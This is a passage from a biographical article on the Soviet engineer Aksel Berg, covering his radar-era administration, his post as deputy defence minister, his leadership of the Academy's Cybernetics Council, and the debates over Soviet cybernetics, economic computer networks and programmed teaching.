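The Academy of Sciences elected Berg a corresponding member in September 1943, less than three months after the radar decree, and a full member, or academician, on 30 November 1946. The Academy wanted people who ran important fields, and Berg now ran radar. His textbooks and the method for valve generators also made him a respectable candidate, but they had been in print for years.

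Berg admitted that he had made no discovery or invention, and on the evidence this was roughly true. The mathematics behind the Berg coefficients was a century old. Kobzarev's group had built the first pulse radar, Fock had solved the propagation problem, and Raspletin and others had designed the institute's sets. Berg was good at seeing which work mattered and getting people and money for it.

He used it again in 1953, when the Academy founded its Institute of Radio Engineering and Electronics, with Berg as its first director. The institute was a civilian one, where scientists could study subjects in radio physics that no branch of the armed forces had ordered. Berg had too many other jobs to stay long. Vladimir Kotelnikov, an engineer known for his theorem on sampling signals, took over in 1954, although according to some accounts Berg held the post until 1955.

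### Deputy minister of defence

The biggest of these was at the Ministry of Defence, where Berg became deputy minister responsible for radio electronics, even though the state had once accused him of sabotaging the navy's radios. The post gave him a say in equipping all the armed forces, and it later let him support the ministry's first computing centres.

Accounts date the appointment to either 1953 or 1955. The earlier year is more likely, because detailed accounts of his career generally have him in office from 1953 to 1957. Biographers who give 1955 could easily have confused the appointment with his promotion to full engineer-admiral that year.

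A severe heart attack ended Berg's time at the ministry. He asked to be relieved, and sources date his departure to either May or November 1957. He may have made the request in May and formally handed over in November, but only the order releasing him could confirm this. His health is the usual explanation for his departure, and Mazhorov says it also led him to give up TsNII-108 in 1958. He left military service in September 1960, at the age of 66.

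## How did Berg come to lead Soviet cybernetics, and what did he want from it?

Berg already supported cybernetics when his heart attack ended his time at the Ministry of Defence in 1957. Soviet newspapers and philosophers had denounced the subject as an American fraud throughout the first half of the 1950s.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action, compares it with the goal, and corrects its next action. A thermostat controls a room's temperature this way, and an animal's body controls its own.

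Wiener came to cybernetics partly through wartime work on anti-aircraft fire. If an aircraft flies at 150 metres a second and a shell takes ten seconds to reach it, the gun crew has to aim 1.5 kilometres ahead and keep correcting as the aircraft turns. Berg's radar engineers had worked on the same problem, so the theory cannot have seemed very foreign to them.

### Why the press attacked cybernetics

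The Soviet campaign against cybernetics began in May 1950, when the journalist Boris Agapov mocked American excitement about "thinking machines" in the newspaper Literaturnaya Gazeta. Agapov worked from a single issue of Time magazine and never used the word cybernetics, but other writers took his article as a signal to attack it. In October 1953 the journal Voprosy Filosofii (Questions of Philosophy) printed "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" under the pseudonym "Materialist", and the 1954 Short Philosophical Dictionary called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience".

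Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science, traces the campaign against cybernetics in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) largely to editors looking for targets because the party's propaganda department wanted more anti-American material. Each critic went a little further than the last. The critics produced only about ten hostile publications, and few of them had read Wiener.

The government funded computers throughout the campaign against cybernetics, and Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had a small one working by 1951. Critics objected to the claim that one theory could cover machines, animals and human society, because Marxist philosophy held that society had laws of its own. An engineer could safely build a computer if he didn't discuss its similarities to a brain. But libraries withdrew Wiener's book, and nobody in 1952 could know that the campaign would end after ten articles.

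### How early did Berg support it?

Former employees of TsNII-108 remembered lectures on cybernetics there while Berg was in charge. Elena Markova, who worked for the Cybernetics Council and wrote about it in the 2007 volume, infers that they took place in about 1952. The date matters because giving the lectures then would have meant defying the press, whereas by late 1955 a leading philosophy journal had already published a defense of cybernetics.

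The early date is plausible because journalists could not see into a closed military institute, and secret libraries kept books that public ones had withdrawn. Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer, found Wiener's book in one such library. But people like to remember having been early, and such a memory could easily be off by two or three years. A dated lecture programme would settle the question.

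Kitov recalled that in autumn 1953 Berg, by then at the Ministry of Defence, asked him for a report and a book. His account fits later events, since the ministry set up its first computing centre under Kitov in 1954 and he published a book on electronic digital computers in 1956. But computers were respectable in 1953, so if this was the book Berg had asked for, the request is better evidence that Berg backed computers than that he backed cybernetics. Kitov was also not a neutral witness. The online encyclopaedia article *Aksel Berg* describes the two men as friends, and says Berg oversaw the growth of Kitov's centre into one of the largest in the world.

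Other people defended cybernetics in public. In spring 1954 Kitov spoke about it to the Moscow Mathematical Society. According to a recollection on computer-museum.ru, the society supported the new science even though its field was "not quite clear". The recollection may not be exact, because it gives one of the other speakers, the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov, the initials of a more famous Lyapunov who died in 1918.

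The following year Kitov, Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev published an article on the main features of cybernetics in Voprosy Filosofii, less than two years after the same journal had printed "Materialist". In *Soviet Cybernetics*, Flores (2022) calls their article the first positive coverage in the Soviet scientific press and names Kitov as its primary author.

Berg's own contribution in these years was mostly secret. As deputy minister he wrote reports on the poor state of Soviet information science, which he blamed on the suppression of cybernetics. These reports are stronger evidence than the recollections, because he wrote them at the time and for people who could have punished him. They do not show that he supported cybernetics before Stalin's death.

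### The founding of the Council

In January 1959 Berg took charge of a commission to consider what the Academy of Sciences should do about cybernetics. On 10 April he presented a report, edited by Lyapunov, to the Academy's governing presidium, which voted the same day to create the Scientific Council on the Complex Problem "Cybernetics". The Academy used "complex problem" to mean one that cut across several sciences. Berg became chairman and Lyapunov his deputy. *Aksel Berg* dates the Council to 1958, which cannot be right if the presidium voted to create it in April 1959.

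Lyapunov knew the subject better than Berg, but Berg had rank and connections, and his work on radar had shown that he could get a new field going. Cybernetics had been called a pseudoscience five years earlier, so Lyapunov had good reason to want Berg as chairman.

Lyapunov also wanted a proper institute of cybernetics, with laboratories. He planned it in 1960 and 1961 with linguists who had permission for their own institute, but Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, did not want any more scientific institutes in Moscow. Lyapunov gave up and moved to Novosibirsk. In April 1962 the Council received the legal status of an institute, but not the larger staff that normally came with it.

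The Council had 26 paid employees. Specialists from other institutions did most of the work without pay, in sections on subjects such as mathematics, economics, biology, medicine and linguistics. By 1967 the Council covered as many as fifteen fields, including "legal cybernetics". The sections held conferences, edited books and drew up a national research plan, which grew from 170 topics in 1962 to 558 in 1975.

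The growth in topics is a poor measure of results. Each topic was work that an institute had agreed to do, and often would have done anyway, and a place in a national plan could help a laboratory ask for money. If the staff still numbered about 26 in 1975, each employee had more than twenty topics to follow. The number of unpaid specialists is also uncertain. The figure of 800 appears for both the mid-1960s and 1977, and since the plan had grown so much between those dates, somebody may have copied the old number.

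American intelligence thought the Council was more powerful than this. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) describes a "programmed evolution" of the field under the Council's "immediate supervision" since the Party Congress of 1961. The party had endorsed cybernetics at that congress, and President Kennedy's adviser Arthur Schlesinger warned him that it could give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage".

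But the Council could supervise very little and could only recommend research to institutes that reported to other bodies. Unlike the wartime Radar Council, it had no patron of Malenkov's rank and no decree setting what factories had to make.

### Making control more effective

In his reports and articles, Berg treated cybernetics as a practical way to make human control more effective, whether of a factory, a course of treatment or a lesson. He was much less interested in whether all these activities obeyed the same underlying laws.

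The planning of experiments, Markova's own speciality, is an example of what this could mean. Suppose a chemist wants to know how temperature, pressure and a catalyst affect the yield of a reaction, and can run only eight trials. The obvious method is to run two trials at the usual settings, then two more with each factor changed in turn. The chemist then estimates the effect of temperature by comparing the two trials in which it was changed with the two at the usual settings, ignoring the other four.

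The better method is to use each of the eight possible combinations of high and low settings once. Four of the trials then have a high temperature and four a low one, and pressure and catalyst are evenly balanced within both groups. The chemist can compare four trials with four, and can use the same eight results again for each of the other factors. If σ² is the variance of a single trial, the variance of each estimated effect is

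σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2

The obvious method gives a variance of σ²/2 + σ²/2 = σ², so it would need sixteen trials to do as well. It also cannot show whether a higher temperature helps only when the pressure is high. The British statistician Ronald Fisher and his colleagues had worked this out decades earlier. Soviet laboratories gained from learning it, and the Council could spread useful methods like this without owning anything.

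Berg hoped computers would help doctors weigh many symptoms at once. Surgeons at the Vishnevsky Institute in Moscow tried this in the early 1960s to diagnose heart defects.

The Council also gave linguists protection. Those who studied language by formal methods had faced ideological attacks of their own, and their work could now count as cybernetics because it might lead to machine translation. In December 1962 the Council and the Institute of Slavic Studies held a symposium in Moscow on systems of signs, which covered subjects as far from radio engineering as folklore and card games. Geneticists found similar protection under the label "biological cybernetics" while Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, still had Khrushchev's support.

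Berg became especially attached to programmed teaching, which he saw as feedback applied to a classroom. In an ordinary 45-minute lesson, a teacher with 30 pupils can question each one for only a minute and a half, so most mistakes go unnoticed until a test. A programmed course consists of small steps, each ending in a question. Pupils who answer correctly go on, and those who answer wrongly get an explanation or an easier question. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner had promoted the method in the 1950s.

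Many teachers rejected this "cybernetic pedagogy". Arithmetic and spelling are easy to break into small steps with right and wrong answers, but an essay on Tolstoy is hard to teach this way. A pupil can also pass every step without being able to use the skill as a whole. Supporters could fairly reply that a machine that handled spelling would leave the teacher more time for Tolstoy. But that would make programmed teaching a useful aid in some subjects, and Berg had hoped for a general improvement in education.

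### A computer network for the whole economy

The most ambitious proposal associated with Berg's name came from Kitov. In January 1959 Kitov wrote to Khrushchev suggesting that the government install computers in large factories and ministries, connect them, and eventually use the network to manage the whole economy. *Aksel Berg* states that Berg headed a government commission that February, and according to accounts of Kitov's life its task was to consider this letter. This commission was separate from the one that led to the Council. The government responded by ordering faster production of computers, but did not pursue the network.

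In November 1959 Berg, Kitov and Lyapunov made the case again in a joint paper on automating the control of the national economy. They described the economy as a system that people controlled by gathering information, processing it and issuing decisions. Clerks in planning offices processed the information with adding machines, too slowly to keep up. The paper proposed a single state network of computing centres to collect the figures and do the calculations.

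They were right that the calculations were beyond clerks, but they were also beyond the computers of 1959. The core of a plan is a set of equations saying that the economy must make enough of each product for final use and for making all the other products. If x is the list of total outputs, d the list of final needs, and A a table of how much of each product goes into a unit of every other, then

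x = Ax + d

Solving this for n products by ordinary elimination takes about 2n³/3 operations. The M-20, the best Soviet computer then going into production, did about 20,000 operations a second. It would have needed about nine hours for 1,000 products and more than a year for 10,000. The table for 1,000 products has a million entries, but the machine's main memory held 4,096 numbers.

Computing speed alone did not doom the idea, because most of the entries in such a table are zero and there are quicker methods than elimination. A worse problem was that factories reported false figures, which a network would only have sent to Moscow faster. Managers hid stocks and understated what they could produce, because a manager who admitted to spare capacity got a higher target the next year.

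Kitov's next proposal ended his military career. In a second letter to Khrushchev, he criticised the Ministry of Defence's use of computers and suggested a network for both the armed forces and the civilian economy. The ministry referred the plan to a commission under Marshal Rokossovsky, whom Berg had reportedly met in prison twenty years earlier. The commission rejected it. Kitov lost his party membership and his post at the computing centre, and his joint paper with Berg did not protect him.

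Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962 and worked on it for the rest of his life. Flores points out that Kitov's version came first. The Ministry of Finance and the Central Statistical Administration each had a lot to lose from a network that someone else controlled, and in 1970 the Politburo approved only a reduced programme. Ministries then built hundreds of separate computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

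Berg's role was to back a younger man's idea with his rank and give it a platform. This helped in 1959, when few people would have listened to a colonel, but it was not enough to make ministries give up control of their own information.

### Machines and thought

Berg disliked talk of "thinking machines". He regarded a computer as a tool that people designed for their own purposes, however well it performed a task that would otherwise need thought. Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet mathematician of the time, argued in a 1961 lecture that nothing in principle prevented an artificial system from thinking, or even from being alive. Despite their disagreement, Berg included the lecture in *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* (1963), a collection he edited with the philosopher Ernst Kolman.

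He also supported research on artificial intelligence, which got its own section of the Council in 1974. This was consistent with his view that machines only helped people, because he cared about use, and a program that plays chess or recognises printed letters is equally useful whether or not one calls what it does thinking. His view was also politically convenient. Critics in the early 1950s had accused cyberneticians of wanting to replace people with machines, and they had less to attack when the Council's chairman said that machines only helped people. He may also have believed it, as many engineers did.

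### What the critics said

Mathematicians complained that Berg's definition of cybernetics was too broad. If cybernetics covers all purposeful control of complex processes, it includes medicine, law and teaching, and it is hard to say what a cybernetician knows that a doctor or a lawyer does not. The Moscow Mathematical Society had noticed the same vagueness in 1954. Some of the original cyberneticians also thought Berg cared more about administration than research, and complained that his plans for the Council would take in "practically all of Soviet science".

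The complaint that the definition was vague was correct, but the vagueness was useful. A narrow, mathematical council would have had no reason to organise a symposium on folklore or protect geneticists. The drawback was that anybody could join. After the congress of 1961 cybernetics was in fashion, and people began to call their existing work cybernetic.

Gerovitch goes further, arguing that the early cyberneticians wanted to replace the slippery ideological language of the Stalin years with an exact one, which he calls "cyberspeak". Once the party had adopted their vocabulary, officials could describe the existing system of central command as "optimal control" without changing it. On this view, Berg's campaign in the early 1960s, with radio broadcasts, hundreds of lectures and a 1961 volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, helped to make the word "cybernetics" meaningless.

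This seems right about the economy, where ministries took the computers but avoided the reform. It fits linguistics and genetics less well. Scientists in those fields needed somewhere to work and publish, and an official slogan that the authorities could not easily attack helped them more than a precise one.

Berg said in 1967 that the Soviet Union lagged in computers. Three years earlier, Wiener had told an American interviewer that Soviet computers were only slightly behind American ones and that Soviet theory of automation was ahead. Berg was probably the better judge of the hardware, since he had been writing reports on its shortcomings for more than ten years and had nothing to gain by exaggerating them in public. By the end of the decade, the government had decided to base its main series of computers on the American IBM System/360, which suggests he was right.

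### Last years

Berg chaired the Council until he died in Moscow on 9 July 1979, aged 85. In 1963 the state had made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, its highest civilian honour. His staff included other former prisoners, such as Markova, who had been held in the Vorkuta camps in the far north of Russia and whom many institutions would have hesitated to employ. The word "cybernetics" was already falling out of use by the time he died, and in the 1980s Soviet scientists increasingly called the study of computing "informatics".
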